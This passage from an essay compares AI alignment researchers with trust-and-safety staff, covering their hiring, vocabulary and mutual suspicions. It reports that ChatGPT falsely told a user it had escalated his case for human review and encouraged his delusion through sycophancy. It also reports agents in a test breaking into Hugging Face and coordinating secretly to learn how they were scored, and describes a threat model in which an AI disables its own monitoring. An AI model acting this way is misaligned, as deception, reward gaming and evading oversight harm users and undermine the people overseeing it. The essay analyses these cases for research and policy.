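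But selection also happens when people leave. Most of the interviewees were veterans of the field. Those who found the work pointless or unbearable had probably left, so those who stayed could resemble each other without anyone having changed their views. The same may happen in alignment teams. According to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026), some of the researchers who built safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026 and warned of the risks. If the most worried researchers are the most likely to resign, those who stay will seem calmer, even if nobody has become less worried.

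Daily work is a weaker explanation for how alignment researchers first become interested in the field. Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, for example, came across its ideas years before either had a job in it, so their daily tasks cannot have caused that interest. Their stories may not be typical, but MATS's risk-ranking scores also reflect views that applicants held before the fellowship began.

Selection probably does more to explain beliefs about harms among alignment researchers, many of whom enter the field because of a belief about AI. Experienced trust-and-safety staff often had no plan to enter their field, so their beliefs probably owe more to the work itself. This difference could shrink as more people choose trust and safety deliberately and more engineers transfer into alignment teams from other parts of AI companies.

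### People who moved between the occupations

People who move between alignment research and trust and safety offer a way to test these explanations. They should keep their old concerns if beliefs depend mostly on who enters an occupation, and their concerns should change if beliefs depend mostly on the work. A few such moves are public, but none is a clean test.

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness, an area where the people harmed can be identified. She then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Before OpenAI, she may have worked on Facebook's rules for its own platform. The Org's *Andrea V*, a directory entry that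 probably refers to her, lists a job in integrity policy there and a degree in English and psychology.

Vallone's career shows that an alignment team can value experience of how products affect people. It does not show whether her priorities changed. She may have brought her interest in vulnerable users to Anthropic, or moved because she had become more concerned about the long-term behaviour of models.

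According to Berkman Klein Center's *Dave Willner*, Willner was head of content policy at Facebook, head of community policy at Airbnb and head of trust and safety at OpenAI. He later co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model for classifying content. He has gone from writing rules to building a model that applies them, but his work is still about what people may post or ask for. His career fits the idea that concerns persist, but it also fits the idea that they follow the work, because he never left trust and safety for long.

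Chloé Bakalar's interests ranged more widely. She began as a political theorist studying public speech in democracies, according to 波波夫 (2026) in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了*, a Chinese-language article about the decline of ethics jobs at technology companies. She joined Facebook's responsible AI team in 2019, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and helped build ethical checks into product development. At OpenAI, her subjects included ethical methods for developing models and the debate about machine consciousness.

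Her research topics moved towards the behaviour and nature of AI systems as she changed employers. The work explanation would predict this, although she may have chosen OpenAI because those topics already interested her. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) reported her departure in August 2026, so she had little time to absorb her colleagues' views. As an ethicist, she also had a different job from alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff.

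Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist closely associated with effective altruism, moved in roughly the opposite direction. He joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic described this as work on trust and safety issues. But the policy deals with the same large-scale dangers that concern many effective altruists, so Karnofsky could take the job without changing his priorities.

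Carlsmith also changed jobs, leaving Open Philanthropy in 2025 and joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the constitution that describes it. His work now affects how Claude treats ordinary users today as well as how later models might behave. He has published essays both before and after the move, so readers can look for changes in his views, but he is not a typical employee, because he is a philosopher who writes publicly and at length about his beliefs.

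A MATS graduate who spent two years reviewing child-safety cases would be a more informative example than any of these. The work would be very different from the fellowship, and MATS would have a record of how the graduate ranked the risks when applying. One such career would still be weak evidence, because people who switch occupations may be unusually open-minded or unhappy with their old one.

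### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A good study would ask people in both occupations the same questions, starting before they are hired. Participants could divide 100 hours of a company's safety work among harms such as fraud, child exploitation, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. They could then rate the likelihood and severity of each harm separately. This would distinguish people who disagree about the facts from those who agree about them but think someone else should deal with a particular problem.

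The researchers would repeat the questions when people start work, and again after six and 18 months. They would also need to follow those who resign or change jobs. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Before hiring | After 18 months in the job | After a move to the other occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The groups already differ | Little change | People keep their earlier views |
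| Socialisation | The groups are similar | Newcomers have moved towards their colleagues' views | People move towards their new colleagues' views |
| The work itself | The groups are similar | Views have changed according to people's tasks | Views change if the tasks do |

It would still be difficult to separate the influence of colleagues from the influence of the work itself, since colleagues usually share tasks. Comparing engineers who build monitoring systems could help, because some belong to Safeguards and others to alignment teams. If two engineers do nearly the same work but gradually adopt the views of their own departments, their colleagues are probably the reason.

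Comparing people who do the same work but were hired through different routes would also be useful. An alignment team may include former MATS fellows and engineers who transferred from a product team. A Safeguards team may include former moderators and weapons experts from government laboratories. If the groups within a team still differ after two years in which harms they think matter, the hiring route has had a lasting effect.

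A reorganisation could serve as a natural experiment. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president in July 2026. The merger changed the management structure for existing staff but not how they had been hired. Surveys before and after it could have shown whether views shifted, especially among people whose tasks stayed the same. OpenAI does not seem to have published any, and a survey started now would have no earlier answers for comparison.

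The study would need about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them. For half a standard deviation, that is 64 people per group. On MATS's risk-ranking score, half a standard deviation would be roughly 10 points, slightly more than the gap between the applicants whom mentors ranked and the whole pool. Two or three large AI companies could probably supply enough staff between them.

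Honest answers might be harder to get. Applicants have a reason to say what an employer wants to hear, and current staff may worry about contradicting their company's public position. An outside researcher would have to collect the answers, keep them from managers and publish only totals. The company would also have to agree to publication in advance, or it might release the results only when they were flattering.

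## The vocabularies of the two groups

People who agree about which harms matter can still misunderstand each other if they learned different words for those harms. No known study has recorded how alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff talk to each other inside an AI company, but each group's papers, glossaries and reports show where its words come from and which ones mean something different to the other group.

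### Terms from papers and forums

Alignment researchers took much of their vocabulary from philosophy and machine learning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contributed terms for technical problems, and later researchers added others. Some typical ones are:

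- Reward hacking: a model earns a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure.
- Distributional shift: a model meets conditions in use that differ from those in its training.
- Outer alignment: the training objective matches what the developers want.
- Inner alignment: the trained model really pursues that objective.
- Sycophancy: a model tends to validate what users say, whether or not they are right.
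- Double crux: two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds.

*Mind the Gap!* uses the first four. Sycophancy is common in machine-learning papers and company reports, while double crux comes from the rationalist community.

Researchers don't always agree on what their terms mean. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that "control" can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for very capable ones. "Alignment" can mean doing what one user wants or respecting the values of a whole society.

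### Terms from rules and investigations

Trust-and-safety staff come from many occupations, and their vocabulary is just as mixed:

- Enforcement: a company acts on content that breaks its rules, for example by hiding or removing it.
- Recidivism: a banned user comes back under a new account.
- Hash-matching: software uses a digital signature of an image to find copies of it.
- Greylisting: a company puts weak or temporary limits on an account that looks suspicious but may be harmless.
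- Legal information request: the police or another authority formally asks for data about a user.
- Coordinated inauthentic behaviour: a network of accounts works together while hiding who runs it.

TSPA defines the first five terms in its glossary. The last is one of more than 30 labels in a shared vocabulary that IFTAS keeps for moderators. IFTAS volunteers have translated the definitions into French, Portuguese and Chinese.

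Trust-and-safety staff use some legal words more narrowly than lawyers do. Copyright, for a lawyer, is a body of rights and exceptions that varies by country. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan write in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology* that for trust-and-safety staff it is in practice the set of laws that results in takedown notices, often in huge numbers.

The two groups also share some terms, because both build and test classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the system flags:

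Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

### Words with two meanings

"Policy" is probably the easiest word to misunderstand. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) defines it as the rules and principles a platform uses to govern its users' conduct. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses, a policy is the model's own rule for choosing actions. Researchers write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. A "policy change" could therefore mean an edited document or a retrained model. A trust-and-safety analyst can say that a model violated policy, but a model can't violate its policy in the reinforcement-learning sense, because that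 policy is a description of how the model behaves.

"Safety" causes more serious arguments. Boucher, who came to the subject from trust-and-safety work on platforms, complains that AI safety has adopted a narrow, mathematical idea of safety and ignored the established field of trust and safety. The industry definition that Boucher quotes covers risks from content and conduct, users' rights and "brand safety". Alignment researchers mostly use the word for preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems themselves. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) would limit the word to unintended failures and call protection against deliberate attacks "security", which would put much of trust and safety under security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to counting alignment as a part of safety at all, because a system can do exactly what its developers intended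 and still hurt people.

"Red teaming" broadly means testing a system by probing it as an adversary would. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that, for generative AI, the term increasingly also means provoking a model into giving bad answers. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described simulating hackers, while a risk-management expert compared the job to content moderation done in advance.

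Alignment researchers may use the term "red teaming" for tests that involve no adversary. In an exercise described on the Alignment Forum, the AI model Grok-4 played nine users with increasingly severe symptoms of psychosis, and a researcher observed how other models responded. None of these users was trying to break any rules. A team that tested only for attacks could report that a chatbot had passed red teaming without learning that it encourages delusions.

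Every such test is based on a "threat model", an account of what could go wrong and how. In trust and safety, the threat is usually a person. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts from industry, civil society and academia. The paper describes the field as a contest between attackers, such as scammers, and defenders, such as moderators. Its "threat landscape" covers who the attackers are, whom they target and how they operate.

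In alignment research, the attacker in a threat model may be the AI system itself. The system might, for example, behave well in tests, gain access to a company's code and then switch off its own monitoring. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) notes that red teaming starts from threat models that reflect different preferences about safety. Two teams could therefore both be thorough and still look for completely different dangers.

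An "evaluation" can check compliance with a rule or measure a tendency. One OpenAI evaluation tests whether a model produces content that the company's policies disallow when a user shows signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Alignment researchers also evaluate tendencies that no content rule mentions, such as how often a model deceives people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches.

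"Abuse" has two senses within trust and safety. It can mean harm to a person, as in the Trust & Safety Teaching Consortium's description of the field as reducing harm from "interpersonal abuse", or exploitation of a service, as in spam, which IFTAS labels separately. A definition in Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) combines the two, saying that people abuse the internet to hurt others, often while using products exactly as designed. Alignment researchers don't seem to have their own technical sense of "abuse". They more often say "misuse", and contrast it with misalignment, in which a system causes harm that its user never wanted.

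### A chatbot that encourages a delusion

In 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks was caught up in it for about three weeks, until Google's Gemini chatbot helped him break free.

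A trust-and-safety analyst might call the model's replies a high-severity policy violation and say that support staff should have escalated the case to protect the user's wellbeing. Severity is how much harm a case could do, and escalating a case means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority. Describing the case this way leads the analyst to get Brooks a quick reply from a person and a referral to professional help, and to write clearer rules for the next case.

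Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT, found that Brooks had contacted the company repeatedly. Support staff sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not escalate the case to the trust-and-safety team. Meanwhile, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had marked the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". It could produce the right terms but could not alert anyone. The claim was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability.

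OpenAI later applied a similar approach on a large scale. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped with tasks such as writing ideal responses and rating the model's answers. The company also wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to sensitive conversations and how the model should handle them, and used them in training. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 complied with the guides 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. However, clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether individual responses were desirable, so a model could follow the guides and still give an answer that many experts would reject.

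Rules of this kind also work poorly when harm builds up over many messages that each seem acceptable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user. A chatbot probably breaks no rule by telling someone once that their idea could be worth billions, but repeating it every day for three weeks could be dangerous. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but this work initially covered self-harm and harm to others, not delusions in general.

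An alignment researcher would probably call the Brooks case sycophancy and look for its cause in training. If people reward a model for agreeing with them about ordinary things, the habit may generalise, or carry over to situations the training did not cover. For example, a model that learned to praise mediocre poems might also praise a delusion.

OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o in April 2025 describes such an incentive. The company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The episode shows how a reasonable attempt to please users can go wrong, though it doesn't establish what caused Brooks's experience.

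The alignment account leads to different work: changing the reward signals, testing for sycophancy before launch and checking whether improvements in short conversations hold in long ones. It also gives a reason not to rely on warning users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. In the model, even a perfectly rational user could become confident in a false belief. The effect persisted when the chatbot could not invent false claims, and when the user knew it might be sycophantic.

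Suppose a user gives their formula a 1% chance of being important, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to praise a real discovery as a mistake. Each piece of praise doubles the odds, so after ten the user's estimate is 91%. But if the chatbot would have praised any formula, its praise isn't evidence and the estimate should still be 1%. Chandra and colleagues modelled a more sophisticated user, which makes their result more worrying.

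Some people who worry about more powerful AI consider such cases relevant to human extinction. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses them for this reason and stresses that they have continued despite companies' efforts to stop them.

This account is of little use to Brooks. A better reward signal might help users of the next model, but it would not help a support agent decide what to write to him that evening. The account also leaves open how the chatbot should have replied. Flatly contradicting someone who is frightened and losing touch with reality may be a poor way to treat them, even though it is the opposite of sycophancy, so researchers need clinicians to help work out the right response.

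Adler found that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT validating Brooks too much, but their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The company could therefore measure sycophancy, but had not connected those measurements to the team that handled serious cases. Later research combines the two kinds of knowledge more often. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, cites work on psychosis, a machine-learning paper on sycophancy and an investigation posted on LessWrong.

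### Explicit and tacit knowledge

A glossary helps only if people can put what they know into words. In a 2026 forum post on acculturation in AI safety, a self-described rationalist argues that this is much easier for rationalist ideas than for professional competence. The writer considers rationalist ideas such as double crux and steelmanning (stating the strongest version of a view one disagrees with) explicit and compact enough to teach in a short session. Professional competence seems to the writer mostly tacit and procedural, and the writer could think of no better way to teach it than sharing war stories.

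A US Army officer about to retire after 20 years replied that the professions have written equivalents, though imperfect ones. The officer compared double crux to Army planning, in which planners separate facts from assumptions and a good staff will not present an assumption without a way to gather the information to confirm it. For steelmanning, the officer pointed to intelligence analysis, in which staff work out an enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. This match is looser, since predicting an opponent's plan is different from finding the best argument for it. Still, the reply shows that a profession can write down methods of reasoning as well as procedures, although the officer said that knowing when to ignore the doctrine is tacit.

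By "professionals", the post's author later explained, the post meant mainly people from consulting, public policy, procurement and nonprofit advocacy, so it is not about trust-and-safety staff. If the claim were about professional work in general, trust and safety would be a counterexample, because it has glossaries and a curriculum written by practitioners, whom TSPA names for each chapter. Dave Willner, who has led trust and safety at OpenAI, co-wrote the first version of the policy chapter.

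Much of this knowledge used to be private because, as Badiei and colleagues explain, companies feared teaching attackers their methods, exposing staff to danger, invading users' privacy or appearing to coordinate improperly with competitors. Experienced staff passed it on through mentoring and conversations over coffee. When Badiei and colleagues began writing a glossary in 2022, they interviewed industry leaders and tried to record how practitioners used each term, not how they ought to use it. Many definitions grew into long paragraphs of exceptions, so the team cut each to a sentence or two and put the details in a separate commentary. The short definitions were also easier to agree on.

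Definitions don't capture everything that either group knows. TSPA's glossary has no entry for "severity" or "escalation", and even a good definition of severity would not be enough for an investigator to decide which of six new cases to open first. Alignment researchers depend on tacit knowledge too, including the research taste that hiring managers look for. Before the failed GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The company launched the update anyway, because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

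### What translation can settle

When two people use one word for different things, they can end an argument by saying what each of them means. Suppose a manager says that OpenAI's April 2025 update passed its safety evaluations, and a researcher replies that nobody evaluated whether it was safe. Both are partly right, because OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. Once they name the tests they mean, they can agree on the facts and decide what to add.

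The two groups can use the same terms and still disagree about how much harm or inconvenience to accept. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 700 of a million users needed help, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 wrongly, for a precision of about 6%. An alignment researcher and a trust-and-safety analyst would calculate this figure the same way, but they could disagree about whether to interrupt about 16 people who don't need help for each person correctly flagged, or whether staff should read so many private conversations.

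Badiei and colleagues argue that glossaries can build trust even in tense negotiations. They cite one that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council compiled for talks on nuclear weapons. Their source is a statement by those governments, which is weak evidence that trust improved. All five countries kept their weapons, and they could agree on what a term meant without agreeing on what to do.

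Staff at an AI company could likewise agree on everything that happened to Brooks and still want to spend next month's budget differently. Someone who sees the case mainly as an injury to a customer might hire more support staff. A colleague might see it as an early sign that companies cannot control what their models learn, and choose to study how sycophancy generalises, even if that helps fewer people this year. They may also want different standards of evidence before delaying a launch. A dictionary would help them find these disagreements sooner, but they would still have to argue about priorities.

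## What each group suspects of the other

Trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers have some doubts about each other's work that don't come from misunderstanding each other's terms. Few of them have published these doubts, and many trust-and-safety staff avoid speaking in public. One complaint in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* was that people portray these workers as "failures" however much they do. Much of the evidence therefore comes from neighbouring fields, former employees and forum comments, and it can't show how common each suspicion is inside AI companies.

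### Neglect of present victims

One suspicion is that alignment researchers neglect people whom AI is already harming. This charge comes mainly from civil-society groups and from AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as biased algorithms. No trust-and-safety employee of an AI company seems to have made it publicly. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls it the "distraction argument": concern about unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from present victims, many of them in marginalised communities. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

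The charge is persuasive because present victims can be found and helped, while nobody can check whether a research project has prevented a future disaster. Alignment researchers reply that the disaster could be far larger than present harms. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Paul Christiano (2022) put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction at around 10–20%. Even a 1% risk of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive.

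But how much good one more employee would do depends on more than the size of the problem. Suppose a year of alignment research lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. That saves eight lives on average, and a good child-safety analyst might protect more people. If the research lowers the risk by one in ten million, it saves 800. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so two people could agree about how bad both problems are and still disagree about whom to hire.

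### Two decades of platform experience

Some of the people who complain that AI safety ignores the experience of online platforms have worked at one. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on fifteen years in trust and safety and human rights, including time at TikTok. She argues that many problems in AI safety closely resemble ones that trust-and-safety staff "spent two decades learning to address", but that the two communities mostly hold separate discussions.

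One of her examples is terrorist content. Social media companies had no formal way to share intelligence about it until they set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which keeps a shared database of digital signatures. By then, the Islamic State group had been posting for years. AI companies could set up similar arrangements before a crisis.

A former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team makes a similar complaint in *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. The work felt like racing through fifteen years of moderation decisions, because the team faced all at once every dilemma that social networks had faced gradually. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, members of Meta's independent Oversight Board also say AI companies can learn from that history.

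However, some of the old methods don't work on chatbots. Before large language models, platforms often found misinformation by looking at how fast and in what pattern people reshared a post. A private conversation with a chatbot has no resharing to measure. Moderators also mostly decided whether a post should stay up, whereas an AI company has to decide what its model should say. Vykhrest accepts that advanced models raise new technical problems, including how to align them and understand their internal workings.

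The complaint also seems more justified about alignment research than about AI companies as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI both recruit people with long trust-and-safety experience, and Vykhrest acknowledges that their safety teams already include specialists in particular subjects. But a company can employ these people without its researchers consulting them.

### A closed circle

Trust-and-safety staff may also suspect that alignment teams admit only people who share their beliefs, though again none seem to have said so publicly. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes a scholarly version of this argument, that the field's community-building and its research sustain each other. MATS's preference for applicants who rank risks in the expected order and employers' reliance on references give the suspicion some support.

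The reply is that most employers want staff who care about the work. Platforms ask trust-and-safety applicants for "passion", and few people would object if a child-safety team rejected someone who thought online abuse was unimportant. This is a reasonable defence of asking for motivation, but a weaker one of asking applicants to agree about which AI risks are worst, because a team that studies uncertain risks has more to gain from members who disagree. Alignment teams do make exceptions. For example, Anthropic's team hired Andrea Vallone, whose research at OpenAI had dealt with emotionally vulnerable users.

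### Protecting the company's reputation

Alignment researchers may suspect that trust-and-safety work exists largely to spare the company embarrassment. Christiano came close to saying this when he worried that companies would use alignment techniques to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive" models, and that frustrated users would then turn against alignment itself. But he was writing about companies' decisions, did not mention trust-and-safety staff, and said he wasn't accusing anyone of making mistakes.

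Forum posts are blunter. One is titled *Public facing censorship is safety theater*. Elsewhere, a commenter complained that Claude would give the same justification for refusing to write a sexual story and refusing to explain how to make a plague. The first refusal mainly protects Anthropic from bad publicity, while the second could save lives. If a company calls both safety, people who dislike the first may stop taking the second seriously.

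Trust-and-safety staff don't deny that they protect companies. The industry's own definition of the field includes brand safety, and Denyer Willis found that staff focused mainly on protecting their employers. But they often object when companies abandon rules that protect users. In *Through to Thriving*, Navaroli (2025) asked two experienced practitioners about platforms that were rolling back their policies. Jerrel Peterson, who directs content policy at Spotify, used the word "horror". Alice Hunsberger, head of trust and safety at the moderation company Musubi, said that a company introducing bigoted policies should at least measure their effects and own up to them.

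People who cared only about their employer's image would probably not react like this. Still, executives were able to undo the policies, so alignment researchers have good reason to doubt that a trust-and-safety department can protect users when its company has other priorities.

### Treating symptoms

There seems to be no first-hand source in which an alignment researcher accuses trust-and-safety staff of only treating symptoms. The closest is an Effective Altruism Forum essay aimed at other safety researchers. It argues that companies have commercial reasons to test and monitor today's models anyway, so charitable donors shouldn't fund such work as though it reduced the risk of extinction.

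Alignment researchers probably suspect that trust-and-safety work leaves the model itself unchanged. When an analyst bans a customer who was planning a fraud, the model is just as likely to help the next customer who plans one.

Many trust-and-safety veterans would agree that this is a problem. Hunsberger says in All Tech Is Human's *Alice Hunsberger profile interview* that she wants human teams to have the tools to "make systemic changes instead of moderating one-by-one". Vykhrest argues that companies should plan for safety from the beginning because adding it later costs more and works less well. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* recommends putting the most effort into training the model to respond well and using filters on its answers only as a last resort.

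Someone still has to deal with the symptoms, because a better training method would do nothing for a child whom a customer is threatening tonight. The cases that analysts record may also help researchers find out what the method has to fix.

### Whether the work carries over to more capable models

The best source for the last of these suspicions is a LessWrong discussion about whether people should join Anthropic's safeguards work. One commenter argued that preventing misuse of Anthropic's models would reduce the chance of catastrophe much less than research on misalignment would, because misuse was less dangerous and closer to being solved. The commenter added that criminals could turn to openly downloadable models, which were only 6 to 12 months behind the best ones.

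An Anthropic employee replied that good safeguards at one company can push others to improve theirs, and recalled that Anthropic's work had influenced Google DeepMind. A third participant thought the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods might also help against misaligned models. Someone who focused on such methods might achieve about as much as on the alignment team, but the participant would still advise most people worried about misalignment to join that team.

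Dave Willner (2024), in *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, gives a more technical reason to think that the experience carries over. When developers train a model on human feedback, people judge which responses are desirable, and the model learns to imitate those judgements. Willner sees this as the same task as content moderation, with the same weaknesses. He describes two failures at Facebook:

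- The company asked 12 full-time employees to classify child abuse material without consulting one another. They had been doing this work for a year, but agreed only about 40% of the time.
- When Facebook first outsourced the moderation of nudity to India, its rules listed particular images to remove and then added anything else that was sexually explicit. The moderators began deleting photographs of people kissing or holding hands.

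Alignment researchers would recognise the second problem. Facebook gave an instruction without stating what counted as explicit, and the people who received it interpreted it differently. A model could do the same with an instruction to be harmless. The first problem also affects AI training, since the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed with one another.

But Willner was talking about the training methods of 2024, and both failures involved material that people could see and understand. Christiano is more concerned about future AI systems so capable that people can't verify their answers. Even perfectly consistent reviewers would be little help if they couldn't tell a true answer from a convincing false one. Trust-and-safety experience is therefore likely to help with writing clear instructions and checking whether people apply them consistently, but it doesn't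 show how to supervise a system that understands more than its supervisors.

### The lawsuits over chatbot harms

Events in 2026 made some of these suspicions harder to sustain. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. At least eight more states sued in October. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

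The states still have to prove this. All the incidents may also date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teenage version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. OpenAI says it has built safeguards for children and will keep improving them, but the watchdog Common Sense Media has found that some of the protections in the teenage version don't work as they should.

If even part of the states' case is right, the present harms of chatbots are not minor. Such harms can also be expensive for companies. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over the effects of social media on teenagers.

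The lawsuits are much weaker evidence that alignment researchers neglect such harms. A chatbot that encourages paranoia may be showing sycophancy, which alignment researchers study. Christiano claimed only that extinction would be worse than present harms, not that present harms were small. The allegations concern OpenAI as a company and do not show which department, if any, failed to act.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

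The opposite charge, that misbehaving AI is mere speculation, became much harder to defend in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated to pursue goals that none of them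 could have achieved alone.

Alignment researchers had warned for years that a system might pursue a high score in ways its developers never intended. This time the behavior harmed a real victim, which gave trust-and-safety staff the kind of evidence they are used to, including a date and records to examine. The incident doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction, and agents in a cybersecurity test may behave differently from those in ordinary use.

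The breach also linked the two subjects in public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* records that fifteen states demanded answers from the company about it. In October, the states that sued over harm to children also accused OpenAI of creating rogue agents. Idaho listed "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in one sentence. The state attorneys general, at least, hold the company responsible for both kinds of harm, however it divides them between departments.

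### Pay and standing

Recruitment is only one possible source of distrust. Pay is another, since Anthropic offers alignment researchers considerably more than the people who enforce its rules. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) is for an analyst who deals with election interference, influence campaigns and surveillance. Its salary range can be compared with three others:

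| Post at Anthropic | Annual salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher, June 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | $425,000 |
| Alignment researcher, earlier advertisement | $315,000–$340,000 | $327,500 |
| Integrity and authenticity analyst, August 2026 | $285,000–$330,000 | $307,500 |
| Child-safety analyst, 2026 | $245,000–$285,000 | $265,000 |

At the midpoints of the pay ranges, the alignment researcher in the June advertisement earns 38% more than the integrity analyst and 60% more than the child-safety analyst. Even the best-paid integrity analyst would earn less than the worst-paid researcher. The gap may be fairly new, because the range in Anthropic's earlier advertisement for alignment researchers overlaps with the integrity analyst's. But there is no analyst advertisement from the same time to compare it with. None of these figures includes company shares.

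Alignment researchers' higher salaries are probably due largely to competition for people who can do machine-learning research. But a trust-and-safety analyst who sees disturbing material and may have to work weekends and holidays around elections could easily conclude that the company values the researchers more. No known study has examined whether analysts resent the difference in pay.

Trust and safety has also long had a problem with status. According to Hunsberger, technology companies often see it as a "cost center", a department that spends money without earning any. Alignment research brings in little money directly too, but training models on human preferences has helped make chatbots successful products. The benefit of preventing fraud is harder to measure.

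Companies may therefore cut trust-and-safety jobs first when they want to save money. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes repeated layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other platforms, and attacks on the field from users, politicians and the companies' own executives. Outsourced teams also lose people quickly. Willner says the average worker on Airbnb's outsourced team stayed about nine months, which would give a researcher little time to get to know them.

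AI companies may treat trust and safety better. In July 2026, Anthropic was advertising for dozens of people to prevent dangerous uses of AI, and its analysts' salaries are high by most standards. But many of its recruits come from platforms where they were easily dismissed, and they may still be somewhat wary.

### Control of research money

People who want to study AI safety outside a company often need a grant, and much of the money comes from a small community. In the forum post on acculturation in AI safety, a rationalist writes that rationalists act as gatekeepers of funding for work on catastrophic risks, and that neither side feels able to say so.

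The post compares this with the animal welfare movement. An experienced effective altruist told its author that other activists were at first reluctant to accept effective altruists, but became more welcoming once they realised how much of the money effective altruists controlled. Some resented having to adopt the funders' way of thinking. Someone running a local donkey sanctuary had no hope of a grant, however good the work was. The author suspects that some AI safety funders see work on bias, misinformation and other near-term harms in the same way as the donkey sanctuary.

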